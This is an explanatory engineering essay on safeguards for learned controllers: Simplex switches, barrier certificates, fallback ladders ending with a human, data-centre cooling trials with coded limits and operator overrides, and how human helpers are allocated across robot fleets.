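In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the machine safe indefinitely. They set no time limit because there is generally no bound on how long the controller needs to overcome the machine's momentum. The switch checks the state at regular intervals and must hand control to the simple controller whenever the complex one could take the machine out of the recoverable region before the next check.

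For example, suppose a learned policy is driving a car towards a wall at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and the switch checks the car every 0.1 seconds. Stopping from speed v with braking b takes v²/(2b), which is 10 metres here, so the car is in the recoverable region as long as the wall is at least 10 metres away.

A switch that waited for the 10-metre mark would be too late, because the car could pass it between two checks. In the worst case, the policy accelerates until the next check. With a for the acceleration and t for the time between checks, the switch must act at a distance of

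vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)

The car covers 1.01 metres in the 0.1 seconds and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.40 metres to stop, so the switch must act at about 11.4 metres.

The safety proof goes one check at a time. Suppose the car is in a recoverable state now. If every state it could reach by the next check is also recoverable, and it can't hit anything on the way, the policy may continue. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately, while it can still stop the car. Either way the car stays safe, and the same argument applies at the next check.

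For more complicated machines, Yang and colleagues mark the edge of the recoverable region with a barrier certificate. This is a function B that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in the starting states, and never increases while the simple controller is in charge. A machine that starts at zero or below can then never reach an unsafe state. For the car, a suitable function is

B = v²/10 − d

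where d is the distance to the wall. While the car brakes at 5 m/s², v²/10 falls at exactly the same rate as d, so B stays constant. A car that begins to brake with B at zero stops just at the wall.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The speed term falls more slowly than the distance, so B rises and the certificate is no longer valid. The switch still acts at 11.4 metres because its formula uses the wrong braking rate. If the car is just beyond that distance at one check, the policy can accelerate until the next, and braking then begins at 10.2 m/s with 10.4 metres to go. The car hits the wall at √(10.2² − 2 × 3 × 10.4), or about 6.5 m/s, with about 40% of its kinetic energy left. The software has worked as designed, but the rule is safe only when its model of the car and road is accurate. Worn brakes or a heavy load would invalidate it in the same way.

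### Conservatism as the price of safe rules

Assuming the worst road from the start would fix this, but it makes the car more cautious on every other road. The table shows how the switching distance at 10 m/s depends on the assumptions.

| Assumed braking | Time between checks | Switch must act at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 11.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.1 s | 18.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 0.1 s | 7.5 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 17.4 m |
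| 5 m/s² | 1 s | 25.4 m |

A car designed for a wet road would brake 7 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. On a winding street where it can see only 11.4 metres ahead, it would have to drive at 7.8 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The distance in the last row is also roughly what the car would need if a person did the switching and took a second to react, which is a good reason to have software do it.

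Approximation makes the switch even more cautious. A computer usually can't calculate exactly which states a complicated machine might reach, so it calculates a set that is certain to contain them all. As Yang and colleagues explain, this set can be so large that the method fails to recognise many recoverable states and switches when it doesn't need to. The switch can be less cautious if it uses the policy's actual command instead of assuming the worst possible one. If the policy is coasting, for example, the switching distance falls from 11.4 metres to 11.

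The simple controller's capability also affects when it must take over. With brakes that manage 8 m/s², the learned policy could stay in charge until 7.5 metres. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for not trying to maximise the safe operating region and for setting no deadline for bringing the machine back on course.

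For some tasks, a purely safe rule is close to useless. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car could avoid collisions by waiting until the road was empty, but on a busy road the wait could be very long. Instead, a neural network controlled the speed, and an emergency-braking rule took priority whenever it predicted a collision. They write that the braking rule may sacrifice efficiency and comfort altogether.

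Their training method reduces this drawback by penalizing the network each time the braking rule activates, so the network learns to time its turns without triggering the brakes. The rule stays in place after training in case the network encounters an unfamiliar state. However, the penalty is the same whether or not the braking was necessary, so the network will also learn to stay within limits that are stricter than they need to be.

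### Giving control back

A switch that never returns control to the learned policy keeps the machine safe but leaves it running on the weaker controller. If the switch returns control too early, however, the learned policy may undo the progress the simple controller has just made, and the two can alternate forever without finishing the task.

Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, pair a learned policy with a hand-designed recovery controller for heavy mobile robots. The learned policy is a fixed lookup table trained by reinforcement learning. A score V measures how far the robot is from completing its task, and is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. While the learned policy is in charge, each of its actions has to lower V by at least a set amount.

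The supervisor measures the result of an action only after the robot has carried it out, so the policy's last action may already have raised V by the time the supervisor rejects it. Shahna and colleagues call this rise the debt. Their design requires any such action to leave the robot in a state the recovery controller can still handle, so the debt reduces progress but not safety.

Let Δ be the most that V can rise between the end of one recovery and the start of the next. The policy can return only after V has fallen by at least δ > Δ from its value when recovery began. The robot must also have spent a minimum time in recovery and be in a state where the policy is allowed to act. V therefore falls by at least δ − Δ between the start of one recovery and the start of the next.

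Suppose V is 100 when the first recovery begins, and the debt is never more than 8. If each recovery must lower V by 10, each full cycle lowers V by at least 2, so the robot reaches the goal after at most about 50 cycles. If each recovery had to lower V by only 5, a cycle could raise V by 3, and the cycles could continue forever. Requiring a fixed waiting time instead wouldn't prevent this, because the robot might make no progress while it waited.

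In 20 pairs of simulations, the robot reached the goal every time with the repayment rule and 18 times without it. The supervisor's stopping rule ended the other two runs early. This is weak evidence that the repayment rule helps in practice, because if it made no difference, both early stops would still happen in runs without it a quarter of the time.

Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials with a 6,000-kilogram robot on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor made a decision every 50 milliseconds, and the motor control loop ran every millisecond. The recovery controller took over eight times, and each time it cleared the debt and returned control. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out such a rate, because it holds only if slippage and other disturbances stay within stated bounds and the robot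 measures its state exactly. Shahna and colleagues say their experiments do not verify these conditions for the machines they tested.

### Filters with a library of fallbacks

A runtime safety filter usually leaves the main controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a safety margin h that is positive in acceptable states and negative in unacceptable ones. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

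rate of change of h ≥ −α h

If α is 1 per second and h is a distance, a robot 10 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a robot 2 metres away at up to 2 m/s. When the robot is far from any obstacle, the filter rarely has to change anything.

The margin depends on which fallback the machine can use, and many earlier filters plan around only one. If the car from the example is 12 metres from an obstacle on the wet road, it can't brake in time, because stopping takes 16.7 metres. But with the same 3 m/s² of grip, it could move 2 metres sideways in 1.15 seconds while travelling only 11.5 metres forward. A filter whose only fallback is braking would have no safe option, even if there were free space beside the obstacle for the car to swerve into.

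*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter several fallbacks to choose from. In each cycle, the filter simulates every fallback a short time ahead and records the smallest safety margin along the way. It discards those that would violate a constraint or leave no permissible command. It then picks the remaining fallback that leaves the widest range of permissible commands and applies the command in that range closest to the main controller's. If no fallback passes, a separate emergency control takes over.

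Choosing the widest range allows the most commands, but it doesn't always interfere least with the main controller. A narrower range might have included that controller's command, which could then have been used unchanged.

Kim and colleagues tested their filter in five simulation studies, with models ranging from a simple indoor robot with 4 state variables to a quadrotor drone with 12. They also simulated a car with 8 state variables on a motorway where the grip changes abruptly. They report fewer failures than with the other filters they tested, including some with one fallback and some with several, and average computing times of a few milliseconds. Outside these simulation studies, they ran the filter on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a real drone avoiding simulated obstacles. The low average computing time is encouraging, but a safety filter must also meet its deadline in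 the slowest cycle.

The short simulations weaken the guarantee. Suppose the filter simulates only one second ahead, and the car is 8 metres from the wall on a dry road. After one second of full braking, the car has travelled 7.5 metres without hitting the wall, so the braking fallback passes. But the car is still moving at 5 m/s, half a metre from the wall, and will hit it at about 4.5 m/s. The filter would have to simulate at least two seconds, the time the car needs to stop.

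Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish fallback policies, which only have to look safe over the simulated period, from backup policies, which provably bring the machine to a set of states where it can remain safe indefinitely. Their method guarantees lasting safety if it has a library of backup policies that meet further conditions. Such policies are hard to construct for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because a newly detected obstacle can rule out a region that had looked safe. A designer may have to choose between a strong guarantee that assumes a known environment and a weaker one that applies to the robot's actual environment.

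### Guaranteeing arrival as well as safety

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup controller that guarantees both that the robot follows safety rules and that it reaches its goal. Safety rules alone are not enough, because a robot that never moves satisfies most of them. The learned part of the system imitates movements that people have demonstrated, such as handwriting, by assigning a direction and speed to every position of the robot's hand. The training does not ensure that the hand avoids obstacles, stays within the motors' limits or reaches its goal.

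The backup is a symbolic controller. To build it, a computer divides all combinations of position and velocity into a finite number of cells. For each cell and each acceleration on a fixed list, it works out every cell the robot could end up in, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors within assumed bounds. It then works backwards from the goal, marking first the cells from which some acceleration is certain to lead to the goal, then those from which some acceleration is certain to lead to a marked cell, and so on. It leaves out any cell that touches an obstacle or its safety margin. From every marked cell, the robot can reach the goal in a finite number of steps.

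An ordinary controller follows the learned path. If its next command would break the safety conditions or make the goal unreachable, the supervisor substitutes a certified command that deviates as little as possible. Once the obstacle is out of the way, the robot returns to the learned path. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the robot learned its movements, so engineers can retrain the learned part without repeating the proof.

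The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions in the task. A hand moving in a plane has two position variables and two velocity variables, so 20 divisions per variable give 160,000 cells. In three dimensions there are 64 million. Kumar and colleagues compute the controller in advance if the obstacles are stationary and update it at a low rate during operation if the obstacles move. If the controller were updated once a second, a person walking at 1.4 m/s would move 1.4 metres between updates, and the safety margin would have to allow for that.

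The tests used handwriting and other movements in two and three dimensions, in simulation and on a real robot. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as competitive with a closely related method that uses hand-crafted barrier functions. They also write that the robot experiments show the guarantees holding in the real world, but a successful experiment can show only that the disturbances stayed within the assumed bounds during those runs.

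### A switch that never fired

All these safeguards work with physical quantities such as distance and speed, so they can't detect a driving model that has mistaken left for right but is steering smoothly along an empty road. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a Simplex switch for this sort of error. It monitored whether a simulated car's steering conflicted with its navigation instruction as the car approached a junction.

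The study was mainly about the text that a driving model receives with its camera images. The existing system supplied separate fragments, such as an instruction to turn left and a warning about pedestrians. Li, Zhang and colleagues rewrote these as connected instructions with distances, for example to turn left but give way to the pedestrian 12 metres ahead. They tested the model on 16 routes in eight simulated towns, with five repetitions. The score was the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for infractions. The new text raised the score by 31.1% for the original model and by 24.5% for a version with additional training.

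No test met the switch's conditions for a conflict, yet adding the monitor to the new text lowered the driving score. The whole measured effect came from the monitor's passive limits on steering and throttle, which applied all the time. These limits cut short evasive manoeuvres that the improved text had prompted. In the wet-road example, halving the permitted sideways acceleration would raise the distance needed for the swerve from 11.5 to 16.3 metres, and the car would no longer clear the obstacle.

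The switch for direction errors never fired, so switching could not have caused the lower score. Without a record of how often it fired, readers might have attributed any change in the score, up or down, to the switching. The study also doesn't show whether such a switch works. Either the model made no direction errors on these routes or the monitor failed to recognise them, and a test would need deliberately confused instructions to find out.

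The result also shows how limits can become outdated. A steering cap may be harmless for a model that rarely swerves but wrong for an improved model that swerves for good reason. Engineers would have to retest such limits after every change to the learned policy. The same applies to coded limits in an industrial plant if a better policy starts to use parts of the operating range that the old one avoided.

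### A ladder that ends with a person

Simplex has two controllers and no human supervisor. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) adds a human supervisor as the last of four fallback steps.

In each cycle, a learned policy, a conventional planner and a library of ready-made skills propose 8 or 16 short sequences of actions. A learned model predicts how much progress each one would make and how likely it is to end in a collision, a stuck robot or a failed task, and ranks them accordingly. A hand-designed shield then removes every sequence that breaks a limit on things like joint angles or stopping distance. The learned model can't restore a sequence that the shield has removed, so a badly trained model may make the robot clumsy but can't weaken the limits.

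If the shield removes everything, the robot works through a fallback ladder.

1. Stop, with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot is meant to operate.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which the shield permitted at least one action.
3. Replan, with more proposals, more variety among them and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Call a human, who takes over by remote control, while the robot records the situation for later analysis and training.

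Zhong and colleagues write that the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds. Success must mean that the robot can continue its task, because the first step, stopping, is supposed to be possible in every state. If stopping alone counted as success, the robot would never try the later steps.

The rules act first because they are fast. By the time the robot needs a person, it has stopped, so the person can take a minute to look around. This works only if stopping is safe, as it usually is for a warehouse robot but not for a drone or a car in moving traffic. On the road, a coded fallback has itself caused harm. Reversing is also risky if someone has stepped behind the robot.

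The shield's protection depends on how accurately it models the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues give no guarantee for loads missing from the model, blind spots in the sensors or obstacles that change shape. A robot with an unexpected load, for example, may need more room to stop than the shield assumes.

In simulated robot-arm tasks, the full system succeeded seven percentage points more often than the shield without the learned ranking over 600 episodes, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.014). It succeeded three points more often than the learned ranking without the shield, but that difference was not statistically significant. The ranking therefore helped the robot finish its tasks. The shield is meant to enforce limits, and its effect on success is uncertain.

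The share of collisions the system failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Zhong and colleagues say this comparison was made at matched recall, which is puzzling because recall normally means the share of collisions predicted, and that would have risen from 79% to 86%. The learned model still misses about one collision in seven, which supports the decision not to base any guarantee on it.

Zhong and colleagues treat how often the robot reaches each step of the ladder as a main result, to be reported alongside the collision rate. They reason that a system that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful. Two robots might each complete 1,000 tasks without a collision, but one calls a human 5 times and the other 300 times. If each call takes four minutes, the first robot needs 20 minutes of human time and the second needs 20 hours.

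Engineers can also use separate figures for each step to find the cause. If the robot often stops but usually continues after replanning, the original proposals were probably too few or too similar. If it often has to call a human, the shield may be too strict, or the robot may be working somewhere it wasn't designed for.

A low intervention rate doesn't always mean that a system is working well. The direction monitor in the driving study never intervened, so its record doesn't show whether it worked. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that fewer interventions can reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished. A company that wanted to spend less on operators could lower its rate of human calls by making the robot try longer on its own. The collision rate or the share of unfinished tasks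 would then show whether the robot had needed help.

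## Cooling data centres with a learned controller, coded limits and operators

Temperatures in a data centre, a building full of computer servers, usually change over minutes, so written rules and people have more time to correct a learned policy than a Simplex switch in a car, which has to act within a fraction of a second. Several companies have let such policies control real cooling equipment and published the results, although most of the figures are self-reported.

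### Conventional cooling control

Rows of servers take in cold air from the aisle on one side and blow hot air into the aisle on the other. Air-handling units cool the hot air by passing it over pipes of cold water, then return it to the cold aisles. Pumps send the water through chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

Each air-handling unit usually has its own PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). The controller compares a measured value with its target, the setpoint, and uses the error e to set a fan or a valve:

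setting = K_P e + K_I × (accumulated past error) + K_D × (rate of change of e)

If the air is 2 degrees too warm and K_P is 10 percentage points per degree, the first term opens the water valve by 20 points. The second term corrects errors that persist, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants by hand.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server floor with dozens of cooling units. Because each controller responded only to nearby sensors, some units could end up doing little while others ran at full capacity. A second layer of hand-written rules rebalanced the load between them. Configuring the controls for a new floor typically took weeks.

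Rules also determine which chillers, pumps and cooling towers are on and what setpoints their local controllers follow. A learned policy typically replaces the rules for setpoints and leaves the local controllers in place.

### From advice to direct control at Google

At first, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used learned models to advise operators. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, argue that nobody can write rules for every combination of weather, equipment and load. Their neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

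The 40% in the title is Google's own figure for the cut in cooling energy. The article calls it both "up to 40 percent" and a consistent result, and illustrates it with one typical day on which Google switched the recommendations on and off. It equates the 40% cut with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. At a PUE of 1.12, for example, a 15% cut would lower the overhead from 12% to 10.2% of the computers' energy, and the building's total consumption by only about 1.6%.

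The operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they told the developers that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The later system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which would be a lot of adjustments to make by hand.

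In 2018 Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision. The system runs in five-minute cycles.

1. The software, which runs in the cloud, receives a snapshot from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software eliminates actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators have defined.
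4. It sends the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits and then carries it out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The labels in the last column are not Google's.

| Safeguard | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Eliminates actions in which the networks have low confidence | Learned |
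| Two-layer verification | Checks actions in the cloud and again on site | Hand-designed |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations of the safety limits | Hand-designed |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation | Hand-designed |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Hand-designed |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the equipment in contact | Hand-designed |
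| Backup rules | Run the cooling when the learned controller is off | Hand-designed |
| Human override | Takes precedence over any action of the learned controller | Human |

Some of these safeguards combine human decisions with automated checks. For example, people chose the limits for the two-layer check, and someone has to decide how much confidence to require from the networks. But only one of the eight safeguards relies on the networks' own confidence estimates, so the other seven can still work if the networks are confident but wrong.

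The failover acts after the system violates a limit, whereas a Simplex switch must act before the machine leaves the region from which it can recover. Acting after a violation is probably acceptable for cooling if the limits leave a margin, because a room that is briefly a degree too warm can usually be cooled again without damage.

### Google's 30% saving

Gamble and Gao report that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. These figures are Google's own and compare the energy needed per unit of cooling with a historical baseline, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of the gain. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, but the system had been in direct control for less than a year, so seasonal differences may not cancel out.

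Google attributes the improvement to additional training data. Dan Fuenffinger, one of its operators, said that rules, unlike the system, don't improve over time. But rules do improve when engineers retune them, so a fair test would compare the learned controller with retuned rules.

It is also unclear whether the controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Either way, the controller relied on models fitted to data.

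### The trials at two commercial sites

Two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, offer a stronger comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller called BCOOLER on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Neither site was a data centre, and their cooling demand varied more because it depended on how many people were there.

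Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller still affected the plant. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the effect on 24 limited quantities, such as water temperature, over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, a combination stayed in the running only if

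average prediction + α × standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ u

Here α was 1. With a water temperature limit of 45°F, a combination with a predicted temperature of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F would pass, but one with a prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1.0°F would fail because the networks disagreed more about it.

BCOOLER usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after applying a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead picked randomly among the permitted combinations, favouring promising ones whose results were uncertain. These choices provided new data for the networks, which the team retrained daily.

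Hand-written rules also set the number of running chillers. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing this number required planning more than 15 minutes ahead. The learned controller chose the other settings given that number.

### Who wrote the limits and who could switch the controller off

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The developers drew these up with Trane and the facility managers, who had never had to state their requirements so formally. The managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but could not list every such situation in advance. The software could guarantee compliance with the action limits, but it relied on predictions to meet the sensor limits, where the managers accepted small violations.

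Some combinations of limits left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The conventional controller sometimes took actions that BCOOLER was forbidden to take, and sometimes both controllers violated limits that were too tight. The developers worked with Trane to find the conflicts and relax the limits.

The limits also depended on accurate sensors. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, to which the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a successful correction. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm without violating the written limit.

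The conventional controller was in charge by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator at the building flipped a switch. Control reverted automatically if BCOOLER violated a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The developers and Trane could also turn BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume control.

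Operators therefore didn't have to approve each action, but people still had to define and revise the limits, repair faulty data and compare the two controllers' decisions. Luo and colleagues don't report how many hours this took or how many times control reverted, so readers can't tell how much human time went into each unit of energy saved.

### Whether the baseline was fair

Trane's rules were a reasonably strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for the trials. BCOOLER might have saved more against the rules in an ordinary building. Alternating days at the same site also gave a better comparison than Google's historical baseline.

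Other features of the evaluation may have favoured BCOOLER. Its developers fixed problems in its software during the evaluation, and the trials took place between seasons. At the site with detailed figures, for July to November 2021, BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high. Savings over a full year could therefore be smaller, especially in a hot climate.

The averaging method could have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues weighted the difference in each range of temperature and load by the time spent in that range. If they averaged percentage savings, hours with low consumption counted as much as hours with high consumption. Suppose a plant uses 200 kilowatts half the time and 600 kilowatts the other half, and the controller saves 20% at the lower level and 5% at the higher. The average percentage saving is 12.5%, but the plant uses 8.75% less energy.

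The trials also counted only energy. BCOOLER saved energy partly by working the cooling towers harder so that the chillers needed less power. The towers cool by evaporation, so it could have used more water without any penalty. This gap is common. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) found that none of 28 studies on control accounted for water withdrawal.

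### How much the limits reduced the savings

The limits sometimes prevented useful actions, but the trials don't show how much energy this wasted. Savings grew during the one trial for which Luo and colleagues give a timeline. The relaxed limits may have contributed, but by then BCOOLER also had more data and better software, and the weather was cooler. The trials were too short to test each change separately.

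Google says it limited its controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. The 30% figure for direct control and the 40% figure for the advisory system measure different things against different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't show how much saving Google gave up.

Lazic and colleagues tested a learned controller on a Google server floor. It fitted a simple linear model to three hours of random exploration within a safe range of fan and valve settings, then planned a short way ahead every 30 seconds. With the same air temperature targets as the PID controllers, its operating cost was 6% lower. When it controlled the cold aisle temperature directly, which allowed slightly higher values, the cost was about 9% lower than with the PID controllers, so roughly a third of that saving came from changing the target. This estimate is rough because the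 controllers ran at different times and each test of the new controller lasted only about a day.

### Learning from the old controller's records

Lazic and colleagues also trained their model on a week of data from the PID controllers. The resulting controller cost about 7% more to run than the one trained on three hours of exploration, because the PID controllers had rarely varied their settings. BCOOLER's developers had the same problem with data recorded under the rules, from which their networks learned to ignore the settings. They eventually trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rules.

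Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of existing records, without trial and error on the equipment. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The main danger is that the policy overestimates the value of untried actions, so their training method penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones.

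It also uses a consistency check. One part of the model predicts how the room will change, and another predicts the change in reverse. If the two don't cancel out, the training penalises the action. The paper bases this on the time-reversal symmetry of physical laws, but heat does not flow from a cold room to a hot server, so it is probably better to treat the check as a test of whether the model's predictions agree with each other.

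During live operation, the policy directly set the fan speeds and valve positions of the air-handling units. The operator at first let it control only 4 of the 10 or 11 units in each room and left the rest under PID control. After the first results, the operator let it control six units and then all of them.

| Units under the learned policy | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
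| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

These figures cover only the air-handling units, which used about 4% to 6% as much energy as the servers. The 21% saving in room A therefore equals just under 1% of the servers' energy. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the water temperature or pump speed, but they did not report the chillers' energy use.

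The table's baseline came from two PID periods in May, totalling 14 hours per room. The runs with all units took place in October and November and lasted one day in room A and a little over two days in room B. A better comparison came from room B in the summer, when the learned policy ran four units for two weeks and the PID controllers ran them for the next two. The learned policy used less energy at every level of server load. However, the PID controllers had their default settings, and Zhan and colleagues don't mention retuning them for the comparison in the way the engineers retuned Trane's rules.

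The policy ran for over 2,000 hours without a safety violation. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, this record would still be compatible with up to about 13 a year. Not all learned controllers have done as well. Two others, tested in an experimental room with 22 servers, saved energy by letting the air get too warm.

Zhan and colleagues rely more on training for safety than Google does. Their policy's temperature limit is a penalty in the reward, and the paper describes no separate check that could block an unsafe command. A hand-written step averages each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. If commands are five minutes apart, only a fifth of a sudden increase in cooling takes effect at first, and the full increase takes effect after 20 minutes.

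The savings are the developers' own figures. Some of the authors work for Global Data Solutions, which part-funded the research and supported the live experiments.

### Supervision in 2026

Most data centres had not adopted such systems when Zhan and colleagues wrote, and *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) still describes PID control as common in practice. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed, 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a working facility. The reviewers classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest there is little evidence about how operators supervise these systems day to day.

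*AI operating models*, an article in the trade publication TechTarget, recommends human approval for risky or irreversible actions, such as shutting down a rack of servers. It gives cooling adjustments as an example of control without human input, provided that the system has good sensors, built-in limits and a way to undo changes. The article describes options but does not measure how common they are.

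*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes transferring control gradually. Developers would first train the policy in simulation and test it with real hardware. The policy would then run in "shadow mode", making decisions from live data while the existing controller stayed in charge. Finally, it would control a non-critical part of the system under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal strange decisions before they do any harm, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them. The first period of real control is therefore still a test of how the plant responds to the policy.

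Newer AI data centres leave less time for supervision. Thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, according to Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned cooling controllers. A PID controller reacts only when the coolant warms up, three to five minutes later, so operators overcool their facilities. Phaidra's agent uses the chips' power consumption to adjust the cooling setpoints before the heat arrives. The company says that in live tests the agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID controllers. It also says that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system throughout its liquid-cooled data centres.

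These figures come from the vendor. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of learning, because the agent had an early warning signal that the PID controllers lacked. A hand-written rule that increased cooling whenever power consumption rose might have achieved much of the improvement.

Phaidra also says that steadier temperatures allow operators to run the cooling water warmer, which saves energy at the chillers. But warmer water reduces the margin that made the slower PID controller safe. If the agent then fails during a sudden rise in load, a PID fallback would start from a higher temperature and still react minutes late. Operators who raise the water temperature would therefore have to retest the fallback at the new setting.

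## Few human supervisors for many machines

In the first section's invented example, the cost of keeping a person on standby made even a perfect selector slightly worse than the learned policy alone. If the same person serves 20 machines, each machine's share of the standby cost falls from 1 to 0.05 per episode, and the average cost falls from 1.30 to 0.35. Warehouse robot and robotaxi companies rely on this saving, but it depends on the person being free when a machine needs help.

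### How a robot decides to request help

Nobody can watch 20 robots closely, so the robots have to request help themselves. Many methods for this build on DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In DAgger, the learned policy runs the robot, a person supplies the correct actions for the states it reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. The original method can take a lot of the person's time. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 version for one robot and one person, requests help based on two estimates, which *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes and adapts.

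The first estimate measures novelty. It relies on disagreement among several neural networks, as BCOOLER's check on its predictions does, but here each network proposes an action. If five networks propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they propose −20, −5, 10, 15 and 50 degrees, the average is still 10 but the variance is 550.

The second estimate measures risk. Another network, trained on records of earlier attempts, predicts the probability that the robot will complete its task from its current state. The two estimates detect different problems, since a robot may be somewhere new where little can go wrong, or in a familiar position from which it often drops the part. Both are learned, however, and networks trained on similar data can output the same wrong action.

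### Allocating people to robots

With many robots and few people, the system also has to decide which robots get help first. Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for making this decision. All the robots run the same policy, so a correction to one improves all of them.

If a robot is still working, a person can help by operating it remotely, which also produces training data. A robot that has tipped over or dropped its load needs a hard reset, in which the person physically puts it back in a starting position. This takes time and produces no training data for the policy.

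At every time step, the system allocates people as follows.

1. It gives every robot a priority score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
2. Anyone in the middle of a hard reset finishes it, and anyone operating a robot stays for a minimum time, to limit switching.
3. After that time, the person stays if the robot still has a high priority.
4. Each free person goes to the highest-ranked robot that has nobody.

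The methods differ in how they calculate the score. Hoque and colleagues' method gives the highest priority to robots that need a hard reset, followed by robots in unfamiliar states and then robots that are likely to need a reset soon. Suppose two people serve five robots, one of which has fallen over, two of which are in unfamiliar states and one of which is close to an edge. One person resets the fallen robot and the other operates whichever robot is in the less familiar state. The robot near the edge has to wait and may fall in the meantime, which would move it to the top of the list.

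At the start of training, the method reverses part of this order and leaves fallen robots where they are. A robot running an untrained policy would soon fall again, so people are more useful giving demonstrations.

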